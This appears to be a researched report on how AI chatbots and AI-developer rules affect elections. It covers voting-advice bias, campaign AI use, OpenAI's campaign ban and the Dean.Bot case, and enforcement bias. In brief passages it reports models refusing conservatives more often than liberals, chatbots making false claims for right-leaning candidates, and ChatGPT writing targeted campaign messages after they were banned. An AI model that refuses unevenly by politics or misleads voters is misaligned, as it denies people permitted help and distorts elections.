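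These are gains on three issues, and people have many other reasons to choose a party. None of these voters consulted Gemini, either. Velez and colleagues suspect that people who bring up politics with a chatbot mostly follow it closely already and rarely change their minds. If so, restricting chatbots' political answers mostly affects voters who can manage without them. But Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to reach a wider public than the online questionnaires that match voters with parties. The users of those questionnaires tend to be young, educated and interested in politics.

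### Answers favor some parties too

When chatbots do answer, they don't treat every party equally. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of the German voters, though it was the best match for only 19 percent under the formula above. The left-wing Die Linke got less than 2 percent of Gemini's recommendations instead of 5 percent, and Gemini hardly ever named the BSW, another small party. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP, while most of the recommendations Die Linke missed out on went to the Social Democrats.

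If 5 percent of German voters asked Gemini and half of them took its advice, the AfD would gain a quarter of a percentage point and Die Linke would lose less than a tenth, compared with the formula. Such shifts rarely matter to a large party. But German parties generally need 5 percent of the vote to win seats in proportion to their support, so a small party just above that threshold could lose nearly all its seats. That party would be safer if Gemini declined to recommend anyone.

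The Dutch data protection authority found a more extreme pattern before the 2025 election. According to Erikson, popular chatbots recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and ignored the middle ground, and the authority warned people not to ask chatbots for voting advice. In a follow-up before the March 2026 municipal elections, chatbots recommended local parties significantly less often than national ones.

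The result for local parties weakens the argument that answer restrictions hurt little-known candidates. These candidates have the most to gain from an answer in principle, but the chatbot often recommended somebody else, so a refusal would often not have deprived them of a recommendation.

Sending voters to a search engine doesn't solve the problem. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) put neutral questions such as "who should I vote for" to four search engines and two chatbots before the European and American elections of 2024. In Europe, the radical right's share of political mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls, and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. ChatGPT also gave the radical right a larger share of mentions than it had in the polls, but about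 the same share as the media did. It mentioned the Greens more than most measures would predict.

The chatbots were more balanced than the search engines overall, but the researchers had only 205 chatbot answers for the two elections, from models that are now old. They also counted mentions without checking whether they were favorable. They argue that being mentioned helps a party even when the tone is critical, which is plausible for an unknown party but less so for one facing a scandal.

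A fair share of mentions is also hard to define. Damião and colleagues compared mentions with past results, polls and media coverage, and also considered giving every party the same attention. Brazil and Mexico faced the same choice when they divided free airtime. A chatbot trained on news reports will tend to repeat the media's choices even if nobody decided that it should.

### Brazil's ban on voting advice

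In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court went further than the developers and banned chatbots from giving any voting advice, Erikson reports. The ban protects parties that the models would overlook, and it saves the court from deciding what a fair recommendation is. It also covers every chatbot, so if the companies comply, a voter can't get around it by switching to another one. Ekō's tests before the election suggest that several companies did not comply.

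Erikson thinks the ban goes too far, because chatbots can explain politics at a level that suits the person asking, and would prefer independent audits. Audits would help find errors like those in the Dutch test, but they are hard to correct when nobody can trace why a model chose one party over another.

A narrower rule would stop chatbots from choosing a candidate for voters but let them describe every candidate. Erikson cites research in which chatbots were fairly reliable at describing what a party stands for but less reliable at matching positions to ideologies. The rule would therefore remove the less reliable part of the service and keep the part that could introduce voters to a challenger. It would help only candidates the chatbot can find information about, so a first-time candidate might gain more from posting a clear list of positions online than from any change in the developers'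 rules.

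## Surveys and cases: which campaigns use AI and what they can use instead

How much a use restriction hurts a campaign depends on how much of its work the campaign had given to AI and who else could do that work. Consultants often claim that small campaigns have the most to gain from AI, because a model can do the work of staff they cannot afford. A rival view is that AI does more for campaigns that already have voter files, data staff and the money to distribute what a model writes.

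### What consultants and campaign staff use

AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the trade association for American political consultants. Fifty-seven percent said they personally used AI tools for work at least once a day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Small firms differed from large ones mainly in the kind of AI they paid for.

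| Employees at the firm | Enterprise or custom tools | Individual subscriptions | Free versions only | Has used AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 14% | 76% | 18% | 33% |
| 6 to 25 | 33% | 60% | 4% | 37% |
| 26 or more | 61% | 42% | 2% | 49% |

Enterprise tools are versions of AI tools sold to whole organizations, and agents are AI programs that carry out several steps on their own. Only 13 percent of the consultants called the cost of AI tools a difficulty, so small firms may lack time or technical staff rather than money for software.

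These figures describe consulting firms, not campaigns. A two-person firm may work for a senator, and a candidate with $5,000 can seldom hire a firm of any size. Anchor Change, a newsletter about technology and politics, got closer to campaigns in May 2026 by surveying 68 campaign professionals. Of these, 63 percent used AI daily and another 24 percent several times a week. (Press reports have since given the combined figure, 87 percent, as daily use.)

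OpenAI's rules allow much of this work. The most common uses in the May survey included research (65 percent) and news monitoring (64 percent). Only 22 percent used AI for voter targeting and 18 percent for chatbots or automated replies to voters, the uses OpenAI restricts most clearly. Fifty-nine percent used it for drafting, but that could mean a speech, which OpenAI permits, or a mass email, which it doesn't.

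Nobody appears to have surveyed candidates about AI and compared their answers by campaign budget. Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* cites a Pipeline Fund survey of nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, 49 percent of whom had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. AI might fill that gap, but the survey doesn't establish whether those candidates used it.

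### Challengers publish slightly more AI material

Researchers can also look for AI-generated content in what candidates publish. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) gathered the names of 12,977 candidates in US elections from 2023 to 2025 and ran AI detectors on the text and images they could find from campaign websites, X accounts and emails. The detectors flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images.

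They then scored each candidate from 0 to 1 on how much of the material AI had produced, and compared 6,285 Democrats and Republicans running for Congress or a state legislature. After adjusting for party, funding, level of office and state AI laws, incumbents scored about 20 percent lower than challengers. The difference was only 0.014, which implies averages of roughly 0.056 for incumbents and 0.07 for challengers.

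Candidates with more money used more AI, the opposite of what the small-campaign claim would predict. A candidate with $237,907 scored about 4 percent higher on AI use than one with $19,581, and candidates for Congress scored 16 percent higher than candidates for state legislatures. Challengers, however, did use somewhat more AI.

Incumbents may use more AI than these scores suggest. The researchers couldn't tell when a campaign wrote its web pages, and some incumbents' pages may predate ChatGPT. A campaign with good editors may also rework an AI draft until a detector misses it. Detectors found no AI in the published material of about half the 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools, though many of those tools handle outreach or logistics.

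The smallest campaigns are probably underrepresented too, because the researchers had no usable material for about 45 percent of candidates. The score also measures AI's share of a candidate's output, not the amount, so a senator who posts a thousand messages would publish far more AI material than a county candidate with the same score. In the contest model, a candidate's advantage depends on the proportional saving, but the share of text that AI wrote is only a rough guide to how much it saved.

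Incumbents can also practice using AI at public expense. POPVOX's *Expenditure trend scan* identified $71,000 that the US House spent on AI tools in the first quarter of 2026, mostly on ChatGPT subscriptions. That is about $160 for each of the 435 members, so the advantage is still small.

### Is AI an equalizer?

Local candidates were already calling AI an equalizer against richer opponents in 2024, according to *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns* (Swenson, Merica and Burke, Associated Press). The candidates said it could take over routine work and free them to meet voters. More recently, the New York Times described "money-strapped campaigns" rapidly adopting AI tools, as quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026).

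Some consultants now accept clients they would once have turned away. Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital told Campaigns & Elections that a traditional television production cost $20,000 or $30,000, and that one employee with AI could now make one in a few hours. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' comparison, a quarter of the candidates had $19,581 or less for their entire campaign, which is less than one traditional production cost. Vangelakos was advertising the firm's services, but the saving is plausible, although campaigns would still have to pay for airtime.

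The largest documented savings come from campaigns that had engineers. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) describes a congressional campaign whose two-person engineering team built its own software for canvassing, phone calls and events. The campaign placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call and connected its database to Claude so any staff member could query it in plain language. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in technology for progressive campaigns, argues that the campaign could not have done this work on the same budget two years earlier.

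A tool like that is worth building only for a campaign that makes many calls. If a call normally costs 10 cents (an invented figure), cutting the cost by three quarters saves $112,500 on 1.5 million calls and $150 on 2,000. The smaller campaign can't hire an engineer for $150, so it has to wait for somebody to sell the software cheaply.

AI ads also come mainly from well-funded sponsors. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by September 2026. Sponsors spent almost $80 million on them, an average of nearly half a million dollars each. The count relies partly on news reports and will miss many cheap local ads. Most of the money presumably bought airtime, but a sponsor who can spend that much could hire actors and a film crew if a developer refused to help.

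Candidates without much money have used AI in other ways. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* describes two long-shot challengers debating an AI avatar of the incumbent, Representative Don Beyer, who had declined to take part. Shamaine Daniels, a Democratic candidate in Pennsylvania, used an AI system to telephone voters in 2023. Daniels lost, but the calls drew a lot of press coverage, according to the Social Science Research Council. Campaigns will get less coverage for using AI as the technology becomes ordinary. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* reported that candidates in Washington, D.C., had largely embraced AI, and that in 2026 callers to the campaign of Vincent Orange, a candidate for mayor, could question an AI version of Orange.

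Well-known politicians also use AI in their campaigns. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that Andrew Cuomo, a former governor of New York, drew widespread criticism for running AI-made advertisements about Zohran Mamdani in the 2025 mayoral race, which Mamdani won. If such advertisements put voters off, restricting them might even help a campaign.

AI therefore seems to help small campaigns most with producing material and large ones with using that material. A local candidate can now produce a decent leaflet or video, but a campaign with a long mailing list and a big advertising budget can show its own to many more people.

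### Republicans and Democrats

Republican consultants use AI more than Democratic ones. In AAPC's survey, 64 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats used it daily, and the gap had barely changed since 2025. Pro-Republican sponsors ran 80 percent of the AI advertisements that Wesleyan researchers found, and pro-Democratic sponsors ran 11 percent. But in Gueorguieva and colleagues' data, Republicans scored only about 5 percent higher than Democrats. That study left out video, which may partly explain why its gap was smaller.

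OpenAI's rule would do more harm to whichever party relies more on ChatGPT for mass messages, but surveys give conflicting results on which party relies more on ChatGPT overall. AAPC found it more popular with Democrats (77 percent) than Republicans (67 percent), though the gap could be due to chance. In the Anchor Change survey, 74 percent of Republicans and 43 percent of Democrats used it. That gap is larger, but the percentages imply a sample of only about 30 people from each party, all of whom had chosen to respond.

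Democrats may be more likely to obey the rule. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 52 percent of the Republicans had no policy on AI at work, compared with 21 percent of the Democrats. Someone without a policy may never have checked what OpenAI forbids. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Gemini because it worked well with the committee's other software. OpenAI's restriction hardly affects the committee's staff, since they couldn't use ChatGPT anyway and Google doesn't ban campaigning.

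### Dean.Bot

OpenAI's first known action against a campaign use of its models affected a challenger who wasn't short of money. In October 2023, Dean Phillips, a congressman from Minnesota, began a long-shot campaign against President Biden for the Democratic nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, started a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support him. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with the candidate.

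The super PAC hired Delphi, an AI startup, to build Dean.Bot. Visitors to its website could talk in real time with a bot that imitated Phillips's voice and drew on his ideas. They saw a notice that the bot was an AI tool and might get things wrong.

Spectrum News (2024) reports that the project ended in January 2024, days before the New Hampshire primary. After the Washington Post asked about OpenAI's rules, Krisiloff had Delphi remove ChatGPT and run the bot on open-source technology. The new version stayed up until late that Friday, when OpenAI suspended Delphi's account and Delphi took the bot down. By Monday, the day before the primary, the website displayed the message "DeanBot is away campaigning right now!"

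OpenAI said the developer, Delphi, had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and impersonating someone without consent. Delphi apologized, said it had misunderstood the rules, and banned political organizations and individuals from its own service.

We Deserve Better had many other ways to reach voters. Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips* reported that the investor Bill Ackman had given the group $1 million. The Federal Election Commission's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2025) says the group spent $2,905,066 supporting Phillips between December 2023 and March 2024, including on television. Phillips's own campaign took in another $7.67 million. The commission dismissed a complaint that the group and the campaign had illegally coordinated their advertising.

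Phillips probably lost few votes because of the suspension. No public data show how many people used the bot, and it went offline only a few days before the primary. The case also doesn't isolate the effect of a ban on campaigning, because OpenAI's objection to impersonation would have applied even if the company had allowed campaigns to use its models.

Delphi's reaction may have mattered more than the loss of one bot. To protect its business, Delphi closed its service to all political customers, including any local candidate who might have wanted a modest, properly labeled version. Delphi had replaced ChatGPT within days and the substitute worked, but the campaign still lost the bot because Delphi wasn't willing to keep running it.

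### What a local candidate can use instead

Suppose a candidate for a county board has $5,000, two volunteers and 800 email addresses, and obeys OpenAI's ban on bulk messages.

The volunteers can write the emails themselves. *Democratic Campaigns Expand Use of AI Tools for Outreach and Fundraising* reports a 2023 experiment by Tech for Campaigns, which supports Democrats in down-ballot races. In it, AI-generated fundraising emails raised 3.5 times as much per hour of work. If the whole gain came from saving time, twenty emails that take an hour each by hand would take just under six hours with AI, so the ban would add about 14 hours of work. That would be a nuisance for two volunteers with jobs, but it probably wouldn't stop them. A campaign that can pay a writer $30 an hour could cover those hours for about $430.

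A campaign loses more if it would have used the model to write fifty versions of each email for different groups of voters. Volunteers can't write a thousand emails, and even a paid writer would struggle to. But in the experiments on persuasion, tailoring a message to the reader added little to its persuasive effect.

Consultants are mostly too expensive for this candidate. One television production at the traditional price would cost at least four times the campaign's whole budget. AI may lower a firm's prices enough for a state legislative race, but the firm has to follow OpenAI's rules too, unless it uses another company's model.

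Specialist political software is more promising. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' data, the most common vendors among candidates who reported paying for AI tools were Prompt.io, with 18 customers, and CallTime AI, with 17. OpenAI had 14. The study doesn't give prices, but Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* found that some payments for AI tools in federal and Texas filings were relatively small. GoodParty.org's *Harnessing the Power of AI for Political Campaigns* (2023) promotes a free AI tool for candidates, so even $5,000 may be more than enough. But many companies build these products on another developer's model. If that developer enforces a ban, the candidate may lose the software overnight, as Delphi's customers did.

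Switching to a rival developer is probably the easiest option. Claude can write honest campaign emails under Anthropic's current rules, and so can Gemini under Google's. Payments for AI tools in the House records averaged about $137, which a local campaign could afford. Many consultants wouldn't have to open a new account, since 74 percent of those in AAPC's survey used ChatGPT, 51 percent Gemini and 42 percent Claude. A volunteer who has only used ChatGPT would need more time to learn a new tool, though perhaps only an evening.

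Some campaigns may keep using ChatGPT. According to Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), the Washington Post found 39 congressional candidates who had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 elections, and described campaigns using AI to court voters despite the companies' limits. Paying for a subscription doesn't itself break OpenAI's rules, which allow campaigns to use it for research and administration.

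### Speeches, scripts and people to deliver them

OpenAI's exception for human-directed work is more useful to campaigns with more staff. A staff writer may ask ChatGPT to summarize a poll and suggest slogans, then write a fundraising email by hand using the best one. A candidate who hoped to use ChatGPT instead of a writer can get the same summary and slogans, but still has to find someone to write the email.

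The same is true of telephone scripts. OpenAI allows a model to draft a script that a person will deliver. If each volunteer calls forty voters, an incumbent with fifty volunteers reaches 2,000 people, while a challenger with two reaches eighty. OpenAI's rules don't let the challenger make up the difference by having ChatGPT turn the script into a mass email or run an automated phone line.

This doesn't establish that the rule makes the challenger lose more votes overall than the incumbent, since the incumbent loses ChatGPT's mass emails too. For the challenger to lose more, volunteers and writers would have to replace a larger share of the incumbent's lost work than of the challenger's. That seems likely if the incumbent has a big staff, but nobody has measured it.

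Whether a campaign can replace AI with people also depends on the task. Harry Burke, who manages the congressional campaign of Maine's state auditor, Matt Dunlap, told the Bangor Daily News that AI had spared the campaign weeks of waiting for a consultant or developer on creative projects. A volunteer can write an email in an hour, but few volunteers can make a video or program a game. If other developers adopted rules as strict as OpenAI's, small campaigns might find it much easier to write emails without AI than to make videos without it.

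### Cheap open-weight models

Defenders of OpenAI's rule can reply that free open-weight models have made most of this irrelevant. A fundraising email doesn't need the best model. Persuasive conversation is harder, but even there, DeepSeek's model had most of the effect that Claude had in the basic-income experiment.

This reply is largely right about writing, since a candidate who can't use ChatGPT doesn't have to go back to working entirely by hand. Running a capable model at home may require an expensive computer and some technical skill, but a campaign can pay a company to run the model for it. That company may have its own rules, so the candidate again depends on a supplier.

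Neither ChatGPT nor an open-weight model gives the candidate a mailing list, a voter file or volunteers. The lack of these resources is a reason to doubt that AI makes campaigns equal, but the restriction doesn't cause it.

A restricted model is harder to replace for public chatbots and automated calls, because a campaign has to connect the replacement to a website or telephone system and check what it tells voters. The California campaign with two engineers could probably change models without much trouble. A county-board candidate would need a vendor, and at least one vendor stopped accepting political customers after Dean.Bot. For ordinary emails, that candidate would find Claude or Gemini easier to use than an open-weight model. Open-weight models would matter much more if Anthropic and Google adopted OpenAI's ban.

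## Enforcement records: when one rule falls harder on one party

OpenAI's suspension of Delphi, the company that built Dean.Bot, is one of the few publicly known cases of an AI developer enforcing its rules against a political group. Suppose OpenAI published all such cases, and 80% of the suspended accounts belonged to Republicans. A company that ignored party would produce the same figure if Republicans had broken the rule four times as often as Democrats, though many people would call the result bias. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on social media, where outsiders can see which accounts have disappeared.

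### Suspensions on Twitter after the 2020 election

American conservatives have long complained that Twitter, now X, punished them more than liberals. Quillette's *It Isn't Your Imagination* (2019) supported the complaint with a list of 22 prominent suspended users, 21 of whom had preferred Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton. Quillette conceded that conservatives might break neutral rules more often. The list was also weak evidence because, as Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* points out, the author had compiled it personally and its "Trump supporters" included the American Nazi Party.

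*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mohsen Mosleh, David Rand and three colleagues published in Nature in October 2024. The researchers found 100,000 Twitter users who had shared hashtags about the election in October 2020. They randomly chose 4,500 who had shared #Trump2020 and 4,500 who had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020, and recorded what each had posted in the month before the election. Nine months later, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4 to 1.

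The researchers then compared the quality of the news that each group had shared. They chose 60 news sites: the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories, mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news. Eight professional fact-checkers rated how trustworthy each site was. Since many conservatives distrust fact-checkers, 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, rated the sites too, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*

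By the balanced group's ratings, the median Trump user had shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as the median Biden user. The raters gave fairly high scores to both the New York Post and the New York Times and put obscure sites such as Before It's News at the bottom, so they were not simply marking down conservative news.

Finally, the researchers simulated a rule that did not depend on users' politics, in which each low-quality link a user shared carried a 1 percent chance of suspension. The chance of suspension after *n* links is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 9.6 percent for 10 links and 33 percent for 40. Under this rule, Twitter would have suspended 2.41 times as many Trump users as Biden users.

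That is well below the actual ratio of 4.4, so the simulated rule doesn't explain the whole gap. The result depends partly on the assumed 1 percent. Twitter also suspended accounts for other reasons, and the researchers estimated that accounts in the Trump group were more likely to be bots. Some bias could still have contributed. The researchers said their study does not prove that the companies are unbiased, according to The Hill's *Social media suspensions may be linked to misinformation, not platform bias*.

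A neutral rule can therefore produce unequal results, so unequal punishment is not enough to prove bias. Rand said the same argument would apply if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them.

In American law, disparate treatment means applying a rule differently to different groups, while disparate impact means that the same rule affects one group more. Mosleh and colleagues argue that a disparate impact on conservatives was acceptable on Twitter because reducing misinformation and bots is a legitimate goal. This defense works less well for OpenAI's ban on bulk campaign messages, which covers honest messages too. If the ban hurts one party more, that party can't avoid the harm by sending only honest messages.

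### Who decides what counts as misinformation

The main objection to this research is that somebody has to define misinformation. If those people lean left, their definition can be biased, and even perfectly consistent enforcement will then punish conservatives more. Flam reports in *Why it's getting harder to study, combat fake news* that a New York Post story accused the researchers of inventing "fake science" to justify censorship.

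Mosleh and colleagues had anticipated the objection. When they used only the Republicans' ratings of the news sites, the Trump group still shared more low-quality links. They found similar patterns in seven other datasets from 2016 to 2023, with people from 16 countries.

Those ratings applied to whole sites, though, and an untrustworthy site can publish a true story. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) looked at individual posts instead, using Community Notes, in which X users write corrections to posts they consider misleading. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

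Between January 2023 and June 2024, users proposed 218,382 notes in English on posts whose authors the researchers could classify by party. About 60 percent were on posts by Republicans. Among the 19,569 notes that other users rated as helpful, the share rose to 70 percent, or 2.3 notes on Republican posts for every one on a Democratic post. Republicans did not post more than Democrats overall, so posting volume can't explain the difference.

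Counting complaints, such as proposed notes, can also mislead. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 were rated helpful.

These results answer much of the objection, but not all of it. Users may challenge misleading posts from one party more often than posts from the other, and only notes that someone has written can be rated. Both studies also covered only active social media users in particular years. Reason suggests that Democrats probably shared more dubious claims than Republicans after Clinton's defeat in 2016.

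The objection applies more strongly to AI developers than to X. OpenAI and Anthropic write their own definitions of deception, and their election announcements do not mention any politically balanced group that checks how the companies apply those definitions.

### Rules against deception and rules against volume

Suppose two parties' campaigns each send 1,000 requests to a chatbot. Party A's include 40 for deceptive material and 100 for honest bulk messages, while Party B's include 10 for deceptive material and 300 for honest bulk messages. The table shows how many requests a developer would refuse if it enforced each rule perfectly.

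| Rule | Refused for Party A | Refused for Party B |
|---|---|---|
| No deception | 40 | 10 |
| No bulk messages | 100 | 300 |
| Both rules | 140 | 310 |

A rule against deception mostly affects Party A, and a rule against bulk messages mostly affects Party B, though the developer has treated the parties alike. The first rule deprives Party A only of votes it would have won by deceiving people, while the second stops Party B from sending 300 honest messages.

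In practice, a filter may mistake a harsh but accurate attack for disinformation, which would hurt whichever party attacks more. Chatbots also made false claims more often when supporting right-leaning candidates, and those claims could count against campaigns that never asked for them.

The findings about Twitter suggest that a rule against deception might affect Republicans more. But someone who shares a dubious link is very different from a campaign manager who asks a model for a leaflet, and no published data compare how often the two parties' campaigns ask for deceptive material. It is just as hard to say which party a ban on bulk messages would hurt more. Surveys disagree about which party relies more on ChatGPT, and although Democrats probably lost more from the advertising bans of 2020, a rule about AI might not have the same effect.

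A ban also has little effect on people who can ignore it. In August 2023 the Washington Post found that ChatGPT still readily wrote campaign messages for particular groups of voters, months after OpenAI had banned such messages.

### What the published misuse reports leave out

OpenAI regularly publishes accounts of how people have misused its models. They are detailed, but they contain almost nothing about ordinary American campaigns.

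The February report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes seven cases, including romance scammers in Cambodia, a Russian content farm, and a network that praised an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. The June report covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russians mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, but that some of their work seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

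None of these 11 cases involves an American party or candidate, but American campaigns may still be breaking the rules. OpenAI's investigators look mainly for scams, hacking and covert foreign influence, and would be unlikely to pursue a county candidate who sends 800 emails.

The February report contains one example of a substitute. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user's later status reports suggest that the operation went ahead without ChatGPT's help.

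OpenAI says it restricts or closes accounts that abuse its models in elections, but gives no totals. Anthropic describes its classifiers and investigators without saying how many campaigns they have stopped. Neither company reports in its election announcement how many political accounts it suspended by mistake, how many users appealed, or how many appeals succeeded.

Enforcement mistakes are likely because the same request can be harmless or abusive. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges this "gray zone" and says investigators look for patterns of behavior instead of judging single requests. This approach should reduce errors, but it may not help a new account with little history. Appeals may be easier for campaigns with lawyers, and winning one doesn't help a campaign if the decision comes after the election.

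Publishing the number of suspensions for each party would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the developer was biased, for the same reason that the Twitter figures didn't. Developers could instead use Mosleh and colleagues' method by removing personal details from a random sample of political requests, sorting them by the candidate they were meant to help, and asking a balanced group of Republicans and Democrats which ones broke the rules. If the developer had refused 90 percent of the violations that favored one party and 60 percent of those that favored the other, no difference in the parties' behavior could excuse the gap. The sample would also show how often the developer had refused legitimate requests favoring each party.

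### The charge that developers favor the left

The audits don't establish that any developer enforces its campaign rules more strictly against Republicans, because they tested the models' opinions and recommendations. They do give some support to the many Republicans who believe that AI companies build liberal views into their models. ChatGPT rated Green parties above right-wing ones, and three models refused conservatives more often than liberals.

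In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against what it called "woke AI". The order told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two standards, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality standard, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, though users may still ask for partisan text.

The order applies to what the government buys and does not regulate how campaigns use chatbots. It could still affect campaigns, since a company that wants federal contracts may prefer to change its model for everyone. But a developer could meet the order's neutrality standard and still have a rule that hurts one party more, since a rule like OpenAI's ban on bulk messages doesn't mention party or ideology.

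OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default and not to hide relevant viewpoints from users. In the autumn of 2025 it introduced its own test for political bias. Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat different political views with equal depth and rigor. A model scores low on Anthropic's test if it defends one position at length and offers a single sentence for the other. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 96 percent.

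Anthropic has published the test so that others can repeat it and check the results, and is working with three outside organizations, including the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, on a wider review. But both companies' tests measure only what the model writes, so they could show perfect balance even if the team that suspends accounts made more mistakes about one party's campaigns than another's.

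### Companies that set the rules and pay for campaigns

AI companies and their executives also spend money on elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came through two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation of AI, and Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, so they disagree about AI policy more than about party.

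OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, promised Leading the Future $50 million, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They gave half of it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that Brockman then told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the rest. He also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), from the public-relations trade site Everything-PR. That donation fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI's leaders favor the left, though it is not evidence about how ChatGPT behaves.

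On the other side, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition limits the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the gift can free other money in the network for elections.

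The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Sledge, using federal records, puts their combined spending slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

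If ChatGPT refused to write a campaign email for a candidate like Bores, the candidate would have reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI's president helped pay for the opposing advertisements. The refusal might still follow OpenAI's rule exactly. The rule also applies to Leading the Future, but a group that began with about $100 million can afford to hire plenty of writers.

There is no evidence that OpenAI has used its campaign rules to help its executives' political allies. It had banned campaigning by early 2023, more than two years before Leading the Future existed, so the donations can't explain why it adopted the ban. They could still influence how strictly OpenAI enforces the ban or how long the ban lasts. Anthropic has a similar conflict, although its rules restrict honest campaigns less.

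The spending had little success in 2026. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A company can also choose to publicize abuses that affect its own interests. In its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI says it banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose owners posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to write comments and draw comic strips blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centers, and Leading the Future has campaigned against candidates who want to stop their construction.

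The fake identities were a good reason to close the accounts, and OpenAI acknowledged that the posts drew on genuine public concerns and attracted little attention. But many Americans make the same argument honestly. In November, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A report about Chinese accounts could make those voters look as if a foreign government had fooled them, whatever OpenAI intended. The company's choice of cases would be easier to trust if it also disclosed how many accounts it had closed for posing as local residents who wanted a data center.
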